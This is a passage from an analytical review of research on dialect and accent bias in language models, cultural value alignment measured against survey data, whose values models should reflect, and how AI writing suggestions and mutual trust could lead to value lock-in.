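Later studies mostly find that dialect prejudice persists, but differ on whether it is hidden. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 tweet pairs with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, all from 2024. Each model rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models were given one tweet at a time, their ratings favoured standard English on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. When they were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking applicants, the differences generally grew, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

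The gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and close to zero for determination. The models rated the tweets' content, though, and a rater can call a casual tweet unsophisticated without thinking less of its author. These scores are therefore weaker evidence of prejudice against people than the adjectives in the earlier study.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on Bavarian and six other varieties. The models had to assign adjectives, and then jobs, houses or courses, to one of two writers. All ten showed significant bias against dialect writers, for instance by linking them with words for a lack of education. In surveys, Germans describe dialect speakers as friendly, but the models linked them with unfriendliness. The association test offered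 no neutral answer, so a slight leaning could produce a large score. Even so, the same pattern in Germany suggests that low prestige, as well as race, is part of the problem.

Both studies found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. This may not contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who named a race rather than a dialect, because developers work hard to stop models insulting racial groups and presumably do less to protect speakers of dialects such as Bavarian. *Aligning to What?* (2025) challenges their finding more directly, because it named race and every model it tested gave African Americans unfavourable ratings. Therefore only some models are polite about a racial group when it is named.

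To separate race from prestige, Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University added Nigerian Standard English, a prestigious variety with mostly Black speakers, and Nigerian Pidgin to the usual two American varieties. They wrote 260 sets of sentences with matching meanings and had ten models with downloadable weights judge the writers as tenants, neighbours and roommates (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Abdullah points out in an interview that this bias lies in the probabilities the models assign to words, so ordinary checks of a model's answers will miss it (Smith, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, 2026).

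Speech models can understand people accurately and still judge them unfairly. Researchers at the University of Washington had Google and OpenAI models score job interviews, presentations and language tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script (Schlosser, 2026, *Accent bias*). The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-Audio 1.5 (何, 2026, *最新研究：頂尖語音 AI 模型評分存偏見 美英口音最高分*). They described Chinese and Nigerian speakers as hard to understand, yet they had transcribed every speaker accurately. More recordings of Nigerian English might improve transcription in other models, but these models had no transcription errors to fix.

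Underrepresentation in training data still causes harm of its own. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that models recognise that a dialect text and its standard equivalent mean the same thing, but that performance gaps build up at every stage from tokenisation to use.

### Knowing a prejudice and acting on it

One could object that all this shows only that models have learned about prejudice, which doesn't make them prejudiced. They need that knowledge to answer correctly when a student asks which stereotypes Americans held in 1933, and a model trained on text without insults could not recognise one.

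The objection succeeds against the association measure. The score of 0.095 for "nurse" is the same whether somebody uses it to study the labour market or to rank applicants. The objection also succeeds against part of Hofmann and colleagues' experiment. Because GPT-2 is a base model, it completes a sentence about what a certain person "tends to be" by estimating how other writers would finish it, and an accurate estimate would include their prejudices.

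A language model can apply stereotypes in its decisions, not just report that people hold them. A mark out of seven for a job interview is not a report of anyone else's opinion, and a lower mark for the same words harms the speaker just as much whether or not the model "believes" anything. If a model had only learned that the stereotypes exist, one would expect them to appear in its answers about the group but not in its judgments of individuals. Yet GPT-3.5 praised African Americans as a group and described individual writers of African American English as lazy and dirty.

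Some models can apparently keep an association out of their judgements when told to. Kondapally and colleagues found that telling models to rate both dialects fairly reduced the gap in most cases, although the effect varied with the wording and between runs. A tenant rejected by such software cannot know whether the landlord's prompt included that instruction.

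## Whose values models express, and whose they should

Models pick up prejudice against dialects from text, as well as opinions on questions that divide societies, such as whether the army should ever govern. Cultural alignment is the degree to which a model's expressed values match those measured in a given society. Most researchers measure it using the World Values Survey, which has asked people in nearly 100 countries largely the same questions since 1981.

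### Putting a survey question to a model

In one survey item, people choose between freedom and security. In the latest wave, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, put the same item to Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their prompt described a person by country and by details such as sex and age, and told the model to answer as that person with a single letter. They recorded the probability the model gave to each letter instead of sampling an answer, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100% so that the distribution could be compared with the survey's.

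The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions and $M$ is halfway between them, then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Jian and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus this number. When they asked in English, the model put all its probability on freedom. For Jordanians and the English answer, $M$ is 55% freedom and 45% security, the two sums come to 0.654 and 0.863, and half their total is 0.758. The other distances below come from the same formula:

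| Who answers | Freedom | Security | Distance from Jordanians | Distance from Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanians | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.296 |
| Americans | 70% | 30% | 0.296 | 0 |
| Model as a Jordanian, asked in English | 100% | 0% | 0.758 | 0.169 |
| Model as a Jordanian, asked in Arabic | 20.8% | 79.2% | 0.016 | 0.184 |

Jian and colleagues say that the English answer matches the American pattern. It is closer to Americans' answers than to Jordanians', but three in ten Americans chose security, and the model's answer did not reflect them. Americans' answers were much closer to Jordanians' than the model's was. The gap between the model and Jordanians therefore reflects both a lean towards the wrong society and overconfidence. Overconfidence is probably common in post-trained models, given how GPT-4o handled the 70-to-30 split in Jang and colleagues' test.

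A model with no information about Jordan that gave each answer 50% would be at a distance of 0.147, for an accuracy of 0.853, so reading these scores like exam marks would also be a mistake.

### What the tests miss

Although the prompt named Jordan both times, changing its language moved the model's support for security from 0% to 79%. Changing the wording within a language also affects the answers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models about the same topics in different words and correlated the resulting stances. The equivalent correlation for people, calculated by repeatedly resampling the survey, is between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country. The models were less consistent than that in every language, and least consistent outside English. A test that asks each question only once, in one wording, may therefore measure the effect of the wording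 as much as the model's stances.

The surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) had native speakers check the questionnaires. The English version asks whether children suffer when a mother works for pay, while the Vietnamese version asks whether they suffer when she spends too much time working. The Hausa version uses a word for terrorism where the English asks about crime. Part of the difference between two countries' answers therefore comes from how the questions were worded.

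A more serious worry is that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use, since hardly anyone uses a model to fill in questionnaires. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested this by having 115 people in India write short texts, including essays about a favourite food, festival and public figure. Some wrote unaided, while others got suggestions as they typed from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, which an Indian company trained for Indian users.

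For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions weren't Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, for example. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, it suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on the Fourth of July. On a scale where 1 means identical, essays written with Sarvam-M had an average similarity of 0.575 to the unaided essays, against 0.559 for those written with GPT-4o, a statistically significant but small difference.

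The researchers then told Sarvam-M that its user was Indian. Every first suggestion was now Indian, but the prose still read like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". A test that only counted Indian foods would not have detected this problem.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to such scores in general. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same eyelid movement but mean different things. A list of facts and survey answers similarly records behaviour without its meaning. They conclude that a model can be culturally aligned only in particular exchanges with a user, not in general. That goes a little far, because a model that suggests barbecues to Indians in most exchanges has a fault worth measuring, even if the measurement can't show which exchanges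 will go wrong.

### From five GPT models to 59 countries

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national survey data. All five expressed values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to the survey data for 71–81% of countries and territories, but didn't help for the rest. These models are now old, so the comparison is best read as a baseline.

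Jian and colleagues compared the accuracy of nine models across 59 countries, using 160 survey questions and 2,420 population groups, such as young women in Iraq. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GLM families and had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Average accuracy ranged from 0.538 to 0.739. It was higher for Australia, North America and Europe, and lower for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income, internet use and quality of government. A second international survey showed the same main pattern.

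Over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, as do about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model, put both figures at around 40%. Across all the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than real Iraqis more than half the time, which Jian and colleagues interpret as a pull towards the better-documented country. On family trust, though, the model was also wrong about Americans, and it seems to have made little use of the country named in the prompt.

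The inequality is systematic, but its average size is modest. Jian and colleagues measure it as the standard deviation between countries divided by the mean. For GLM-4-9B this is 0.0486, so the standard deviation is

$$0.0486\times0.739=0.036$$

The gap between the best and worst models was 0.20, more than five times as large. A researcher simulating Iraqis would gain more from choosing a better model than from choosing a better-recorded country. The average also obscures misses as large as the one on family trust, because it includes questions that people answer in much the same way everywhere. Larger models were not necessarily more even, since the largest of the nine, Qwen2.5-72B, was the least even. All nine date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may do better.

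### Does scarce data explain the gap?

The obvious explanation is that models are trained on less text from the countries they get wrong. The main evidence comes from Kazemi and colleagues, who took 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili, and asked GPT-4o 94 survey questions in each language as if it were a citizen of that country. They counted an answer as an error if it missed the survey average by at least half of that average. The logarithm of each language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variance in error rates. The error rate for the least-resourced languages was more than five times that for the best-resourced. For the older GPT-4-turbo, the logarithm accounted for 72% of the variance.

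These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 21 data points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 44% runs from about 10% to about 70%. The sample also excludes Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate despite a sizeable share of websites. Kazemi and colleagues had reasons to exclude it, including 18 questions missing from the Chinese survey, but keeping it would probably have weakened the correlation.

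The rule for errors creates a subtler problem because it is stricter when a country's average is low. If the average is 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, the model can be more than three points off and still pass. If the average is 2, an answer of 3 is an error. The survey's moral questions run from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"), so the rule is strictest for countries where people most firmly condemn things such as divorce or homosexuality. Many of those countries also have languages with few websites. Ethical values were one of three subjects on which low-resource languages had clearly more errors, and the rule may have caused some of that difference.

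The measure of online text is also unreliable. Kazemi and colleagues put Hindi at 0.04% of websites and were surprised that GPT-4o did so well on it. They suggest that the model learned about India from English text, which is plausible. But OBDILCI puts Hindi at 3.8%. On a logarithmic scale, that figure would move Hindi about a third of the way from the bottom of the range to the top, and GPT-4o's result would be much less surprising.

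#### Fluent models with the wrong values

Models do not consistently match a country's values better as they improve in its language, which suggests that a shortage of text is not the only reason they get those values wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying people on a topic, counted the invented answers for and against, and correlated these counts with real survey results. In all four languages, Google's Gemma models matched local values better as their language skills improved. Among OpenAI's models, better language skills went with a closer match in English, a worse match in Dutch and no significant change in Danish or Portuguese.

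This experiment provides little evidence about the effects of scarce training text, because all four languages are well supplied with it. The results do cast doubt on the idea that models simply have American values. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones, but in Portuguese none were. The models also resembled real societies much less than those societies generally resemble one another. The best correlation between any model and a real population was about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95.

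Agarwal and colleagues found something similar in India. They compared six models built for Indian languages with six general ones, and placed them all on a well-known map that reduces ten survey questions to two dimensions. With the questions asked in the ordinary way, the United States was closer to India than any of the six Indian models was. On 94 other questions that divide Indians from Americans, no model leaned significantly towards India. One of those questions asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern:

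| Answer | Indians | Americans | Llama-3.1-8B | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | under 1% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 99% | 98% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Regional training sometimes made models worse. Sarvam-M answered 35% of questions about Indian etiquette correctly, compared with 61% for the French model it was built from. In one case, Sarvam-M approved of passing the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

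Agarwal and colleagues take results like these as support for the scarcity explanation, though others often cite them against it. The researchers found that almost every Indian model was trained to follow instructions on examples that were few or translated from English. Such training adds very little Indian text, so it is a poor test of how Indian text would affect a model.

#### Correlation and cause

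Countries with many websites also tend to be richer and have more of their people online, and their values may be closer to those of the people who build and rate models. Any of these factors could produce the correlation that Kazemi and colleagues found. Isolating the effect of text would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of text from the same country.

Some evidence comes closer to an experiment. When Jian and colleagues included in the prompt how the same group of people had answered three related questions, nearly all the models became more accurate, and GLM-4-9B's inequality fell by almost half, from 0.0486 to 0.0255. Missing information is therefore part of the problem. But exact survey results are far more useful for this purpose than ordinary web pages, and further training on text in six languages brought only small and uneven gains.

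Developers' choices matter as well. Each language's share of the web changed little between GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, yet the variance it explained fell from 72% to 44%. Kazemi and colleagues think OpenAI used new data or methods. Part of the change was a rise in errors for some well-resourced languages, including American English.

Llama calls military rule "very bad" 99% of the time, but only 63% of Americans do. A shortage of Indian text might explain why a model answers like an American, but it can't explain this gap. Post-training that rewards the most popular answer would produce it, though this is a guess because the experiment didn't include the base model.

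Pretraining alone can distort values. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which an early version of GPT-3, with little post-training, summarised texts from several countries. Its summaries presented Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because committees from many countries had already negotiated the wording. The researchers chose the texts by hand, so the examples show that such shifts happened but can't be used to estimate how often.

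Scarcity of training data is probably one of several causes. It matters most where a model lacks the relevant information, and less where the model has the information but doesn't use it.

### Knowing a country's values and acting on them

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) separated these two cases using a deliberately harmless subject, units of measurement. They wrote 4,992 conversations in which a user from one of ten countries drops hints about where they live, such as the name of a French shop, and then asks about a picture. In the main test, the question was about something like a temperature or a price. For example, a French user should get a temperature in Celsius and an American user should get it in Fahrenheit.

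After one hint, the best models could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they were nearly always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models chose units about as accurately as they named the country. They already had the information about the country and its units but hadn't combined it.

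Without any hints, the models that guessed a country usually chose the United States, but they preferred metric units, which Americans mostly don't use. Evidently, a model's defaults can come from different places depending on the question.

In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) looked for the same gap inside a small Gemma model. They had it write 270 introductions to research articles as a British or a Chinese academic. A simple classifier could identify the assigned nationality from the model's internal numbers with 97% accuracy, but the researchers found no significant differences in style between the finished texts. The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt stated the nationality. We would expect some trace of it to remain inside the model, and that trace needn't affect the writing.

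Acting on a user's background is plainly helpful for units but may not be for values. A model could accurately report that nine in ten Jordanians put security first and still help the tenth argue for freedom. The tests above all measure distance from survey results, with the survey taken as the correct answer. That makes sense for simulating a population, but whether a model should also advise people according to the survey is a moral question that better measurement won't settle.

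### What should a model match?

Suppose that 90% of a country's people think nobody should be free to leave the majority religion. The other 10% depend on that freedom, because they have left or want to. A young woman who lives there asks a model whether it would be wrong for her to leave. For simplicity, let the world contain only her country and three others:

| Country | People | Reject the right |
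|---|---|---|
| Hers | 10 million | 90% |
| Second | 1,000 million | 70% |
| Third | 50 million | 20% |
| Fourth | 40 million | 10% |

If the model matches the world's people, each counted once, it answers that leaving is wrong, because 66% reject the right. This target is appealing because it treats individuals equally. But the second country, with 91% of the people, effectively decides for everyone, and the woman's need for the right counts no more than a stranger's distaste for it.

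If each society has equal weight, the average is 47.5%, and a narrow majority now supports her. Small societies no longer disappear, which appeals to anyone worried about a lopsided record. But the result depends on how one counts societies. If the second country split into two with the same opinions, the average would rise to 52% and the answer would flip, although nobody had changed their mind. Equal weighting would also make one person in Tuvalu count for more than 100,000 people in India.

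For this woman, matching the user's own society is the worst of the three targets, although it sounds more respectful and most tests of cultural alignment assume it. A model that sampled its answers in proportion to opinion in her society would tell her nine times in ten that she was wrong to leave, and one that always gave the most likely answer would tell her so every time. This target also equates her society with its majority, although she belongs to that society as much as they do.

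A model could instead match each user's own views. It would then support her, but it would also support a father who asked how to stop her. Miao and colleagues warn that this tailoring can create echo chambers and reinforce stereotypes.

The last option is to ask what people would agree to under a fair procedure. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Suppose that losing the right costs each person who depends on it $L$, and that each of the others suffers a smaller harm $c$ from seeing people leave. Someone with a 10% chance of needing the right would want it protected if

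$$0.1L>0.9c$$

which means that $L$ is more than nine times $c$. If leaving the religion means prison, that seems an easy test to pass. (Rawls himself rejected this kind of averaging and gave priority to whoever would be worst off, which would protect her more firmly.)

Real procedures are harder to make fair. An assembly drawn by lot from her country would have about nine opponents of the right for every supporter, so a simple vote would go about 90% against it. To protect her, the procedure needs limits on what a majority may decide, and somebody has to choose those limits. Kazemi and colleagues, who raise the case of majorities that would restrict LGBTQ people, suggest that governments, companies and civil society agree on a minimum standard, much as states did in the Geneva Conventions. Johnson and colleagues note that some critics think even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights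 favours Western liberal values.

That criticism is weaker here than it might seem. The woman is from the country herself, so a model that declined to repeat the majority's verdict would be taking a side in a domestic argument. A survey can't settle that argument, because it shows what people believe is right, which, as Johnson and colleagues stress, doesn't establish what is right. The 90% figure may also be inaccurate, since people who depend on a forbidden right have good reason to hide that from an interviewer.

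How a model uses different views matters as well as whose views they are. Agarwal and colleagues describe three options from earlier work by Sorensen and others. A model can present a range of views in every answer, adopt whichever view the user asks for, or give each view in proportion to how many people hold it. The last suits a simulated opinion poll but is bad for advice to one person. If the model presented a range of views, the woman would at least learn that a tenth of her country agrees with her.

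No single target suits every task. If a journalist asks what people in her country think, the model should report that 90% reject the right, since softening the figure would mislead her. If somebody there wants help planning a wedding, local custom is a sensible default. When a basic freedom is at stake, the size of the majority shouldn't decide the answer, and a minimum standard that protects minorities is easier to defend than any of the averages. No such standard for AI is universally accepted, though more than 40 countries have adopted the OECD's general principles.

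### Can generative AI ever be representative?

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* that the search for the right target is a mistake because generative AI can never be representative. They start from archival silence, the gaps in the historical record that no calculation can fill. Scholars of slavery have spent decades learning to work with such gaps and do not expect the record ever to be complete. Klein and colleagues hold that every dataset has a perspective, much as Caswell does for archivists. They advise developers to document the perspectives in the dataset they have instead of seeking a representative one.

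Orlowski and colleagues reach a similar view with a different argument. They compare a culture to a fractal, which shows new detail however closely one looks, and a model of a culture to a flat map of the globe, which has to distort something. They recommend choosing one specific context and trying to do well there.

Both arguments refute the claim that a model could represent a culture completely, but they don't show that one model can't be more representative than another. The World Values Survey's interviews with 1,200 Iraqis don't capture everything about Iraq, but they are a far better guide to how many Iraqis trust their families than GLM-4-9B was. In statistics, a sample only has to be representative of a stated population for a stated purpose.

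The comparison with maps supports this more modest standard. No flat map can keep both angles and areas correct, so navigators use one kind and people comparing the sizes of countries use another, and both can say how large the errors are. A developer could publish the distance between a model's answers and each country's survey answers, along with the language and wording of the questions. This would document the model's perspective, as Klein and colleagues recommend, and show whether the next version's answers were any closer to Iraq's.

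## When persistence becomes value lock-in

The argument's fourth premise is that model output shapes people and later data, and its fifth is that the result therefore becomes hard to reverse. A biased model is not yet a case of lock-in, since its developers might fix it next month.

### Value-lock and value lock-in

Value-lock differs from value lock-in. Bender and colleagues use "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings", meaning that it keeps presenting them as settled after many people have abandoned them. The term describes technology, so a society could drop an idea completely while its chatbots went on repeating it.

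The term "value lock-in" comes from writers on the very long-term future, who apply it to people. *Value lock-in*, an entry on an effective altruism forum, defines it as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth. The philosopher William MacAskill popularised the idea in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. His main fear is that a government or company will use advanced AI to take control and then keep its values in force for as long as civilisation lasts.

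In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's book mixes two processes. One power might take over and freeze its values, or long competition between many groups might make the "fittest" values the most common. Hanson also doubts that immortality makes values stable, since firms and cities outlive their members and still change their values a great deal. Similarly, a language model's weights can be stored unchanged forever, but they influence people only while somebody runs them.

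MacAskill has since become less fond of the term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody could leave, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course but never do. He prefers the definition in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), under which global value lock-in happens when powerful actors who might have adopted many different values come to hold only a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt others. MacAskill accepts that this definition does not sharply distinguish lock-in from other cases in which past events set a society's course.

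*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) applied the term "lock-in" to ordinary chatbots. It defines lock-in as a state in which some values or beliefs persistently dominate and the alternatives fade away. This definition fits unrepresentative training data best because it doesn't require a dictator and can apply to a single belief in a single population.

### Three marks of lock-in

These definitions suggest three signs of value lock-in: one set of values dominates, the alternatives are nearly gone, and the situation withstands contrary pressure. The third sign is more useful than "irreversible" because people can observe whether the situation changes in response to evidence, protest or a competing product, but they can't observe that it will never change.

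Consider a hypothetical country where half of brides marry in white and half in red:

| What happens next | Name | One custom dominates | The other is nearly gone | Withstands pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot puts almost every bride in white, while half of real brides still wear red | Bias | Only in the chatbot | No | Unknown |
| People who write with the chatbot describe their weddings in more and more similar phrases | Homogenisation | Increasingly | No | Unknown |
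| White wins because the first online shop happened to stock it, and a rival shop could still bring red back | Path dependence | Yes | No | No |
| Hardly anyone makes red dresses any more, and a well-funded campaign to revive them fails | Lock-in | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Path dependence is the claim that past events could easily have gone another way. Most path-dependent outcomes can still be changed. Homogenisation is a process that can stop or reverse.

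None of the marks requires the values to be bad. A world that had permanently given up slavery would have all three. MacAskill's book describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

### The argument for value-lock

Bender and colleagues' argument has roughly these steps:

1. Social movements change what a society accepts, partly by changing the language people use.
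2. A model learns from text that somebody collected before a certain date, so it misses later changes.
3. Training a large model costs so much that even big companies can't do it often enough to keep up.
4. Further training on a smaller dataset might help, but only if developers choose the data carefully and can test whether the model has picked up the new understanding.
5. Technology built on such models will therefore tend to keep older understandings in place.

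Their example is Black Lives Matter. They cite research that found that as the movement grew, Wikipedia's volunteers covered more shootings of Black people and published the articles sooner. While writing about new shootings, the volunteers also created and updated articles about earlier ones, connecting separate incidents into a larger story. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would therefore lack both the new events and the new account of old ones.

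Even a frequently retrained model would learn the slant in how the media cover social movements. A movement that journalists ignore leaves little text behind, and Bender and colleagues cite studies showing that the media tend to overlook peaceful protest and to cover violent protest critically.

The third step has weakened most over time, because by 2026 the largest developers were releasing new models several times a year. But a new release does not require new pretraining. Developers can instead give an old base model new post-training, which needs far less data and is far cheaper. OpenAI released four successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo between March 2023 and early 2024, and its documentation gave September 2021 as the end of the training data for all of them.

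Whether this is enough depends on how deeply post-training changes a model's values. Hofmann and colleagues' results on dialect are discouraging. GPT-3.5 described African Americans as a group much more favourably than GPT-3 did, but it rated people who wrote in African American English almost as badly as GPT-3 had. Post-training might likewise teach a model a movement's vocabulary within weeks but leave the associations that the movement objects to. This form of value lock-in would be harder to notice because the model's open statements would be up to date. However, the comparison involves only two old models, and newer methods may change a model's values more deeply.

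Even full retraining wouldn't solve the problem at once, because old text outnumbers new text. Suppose a corpus contains 20 years of writing about police shootings, with the same amount from each year, and every writer adopts a new way of describing them tomorrow. After $k$ years, the new description's share of the corpus is

$$\frac{k}{20+k}$$

The new description's share is about 5% after one year, 33% after ten and 50% after twenty. Even if a developer retrained the model every week, the old description would remain the most likely answer for twenty years, and software that always picks the most likely answer would not produce the new one during that time. In practice, developers can give recent text more weight, and when a question is about a recent event, the model's answer will draw more on what people wrote about that event. Many products also search the web before answering. Developers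 therefore largely control how long the delay lasts.

They may not want to shorten it, though. MacAskill's essay argues that societies have changed partly because new generations don't inherit their parents' values exactly, and that this source of change could end once people can design the minds that come after them. A company that tuned each new model to the same values would be doing this on a small scale, and frequent releases would renew old values instead of replacing them.

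In all these cases, value-lock is a delay in technology. It turns into value lock-in only if people come round to the technology's view.

### What suggestions do to people's writing

Some of the researchers who tested Sarvam-M in India had earlier run the best-known experiment on this question. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 randomly selected Indians and 29 randomly selected Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

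The suggestions supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. They saved both groups time, but each accepted suggestion sped up the Indians less.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier could tell Indian from American writers | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
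| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 (54%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Indians who chose Christmas as their favourite festival | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 5 of 36 (13.9%) |

The emails are striking because they mentioned no dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's background. The classifier's 60% accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Corrected grammar can't explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

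Part of the effect was that everyone's writing moved towards the model's, and texts also became more alike within each country. To find which group moved more towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had suggestions in one country with people who had none in the other. Suggestions moved Indians' texts towards unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' texts towards unaided Indian ones by 0.12. The content changed as well. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who had suggestions wrote of gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

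People's choices changed much less than their style. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet hardly any more Indians chose it. The share choosing Indian public figures fell from 54% to 44%, but that could easily be chance. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 16.

The similarity result is also less certain than the published significance test implies, because the test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote the texts. Text length can also affect similarity scores, but this is unlikely to have mattered here because the four groups in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment wrote texts of similar length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the effect by cutting 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words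 and to their first 150. With one common language model, the average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones.

Later studies have mostly extended the experiment rather than repeating it. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one without an AI draft, one with a direct draft available, and one with an indirect draft full of apologies and softened requests. Both groups wrote more like the drafts they were given. The direct draft influenced Japanese employees more, and the indirect draft influenced Americans more, so the effect isn't limited to Western models or non-Western users.

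Some of that pattern is expected, because a draft in a writer's usual style leaves little room for change. Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts that differed most in style, and everyone wrote the unaided email first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. In a more reassuring side result, all three companies' models wrote more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese user would not simply get an American email in translation.

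Other work suggests that the influence goes beyond style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes randomised trials in which language models changed the views and judgements people expressed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) finds that controlled studies only partly support the idea of homogenisation. In one of those studies, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more like one another.

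Everyday use of language models seems to have a weaker effect than these experiments. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that abstracts of research papers have carried fainter traces of their authors' native languages since language models became common. The traces faded by more than this when the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract.

For lock-in, the important question is whether a model's influence lasts after people stop using it. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this, since they didn't have people write again without suggestions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. If most effects fade like this, a model could lock in people's values only by continuing to influence them.

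### How trust could make a belief permanent

Qiu and colleagues argue that people and AI constantly learn from each other, and that this loop can lock in a false belief.

In the mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number, such as the temperature of a lake. In each round, each of them takes a measurement that is noisy but right on average. Each person and the AI also exchange their latest estimates and how confident they are in them, but the people don't talk to one another. Everyone, including the AI, then combines their own measurements with what they received.

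Two numbers describe trust. The AI counts each person's stated evidence at $\lambda_1$ times its face value, and each person counts the AI's at $\lambda_2$ times. A trust of 1 means taking the other's evidence as seriously as one's own, and a trust of 0 means ignoring it. If $q$ is confidence, expressed as the number of measurements that would justify it, then

$$q_{\text{person}}(t+1)=(t+1)+\lambda_2\,q_{\text{AI}}(t)$$

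$$q_{\text{AI}}(t+1)=(t+1)+(N-1)\lambda_1\,q_{\text{person}}(t)$$

The flaw is double counting. The AI's estimate already includes what each person told it, but people treat it as independent evidence, become more confident, and report that confidence back to the AI. Putting one equation into the other shows that every two rounds, old confidence gets multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Real evidence grows steadily, so it can't keep up if

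$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With $N=101$, the condition is $100\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$. It holds whenever both trust values exceed 0.1, so people and AI could discount each other's evidence by almost 90% and still end up in lock-in.

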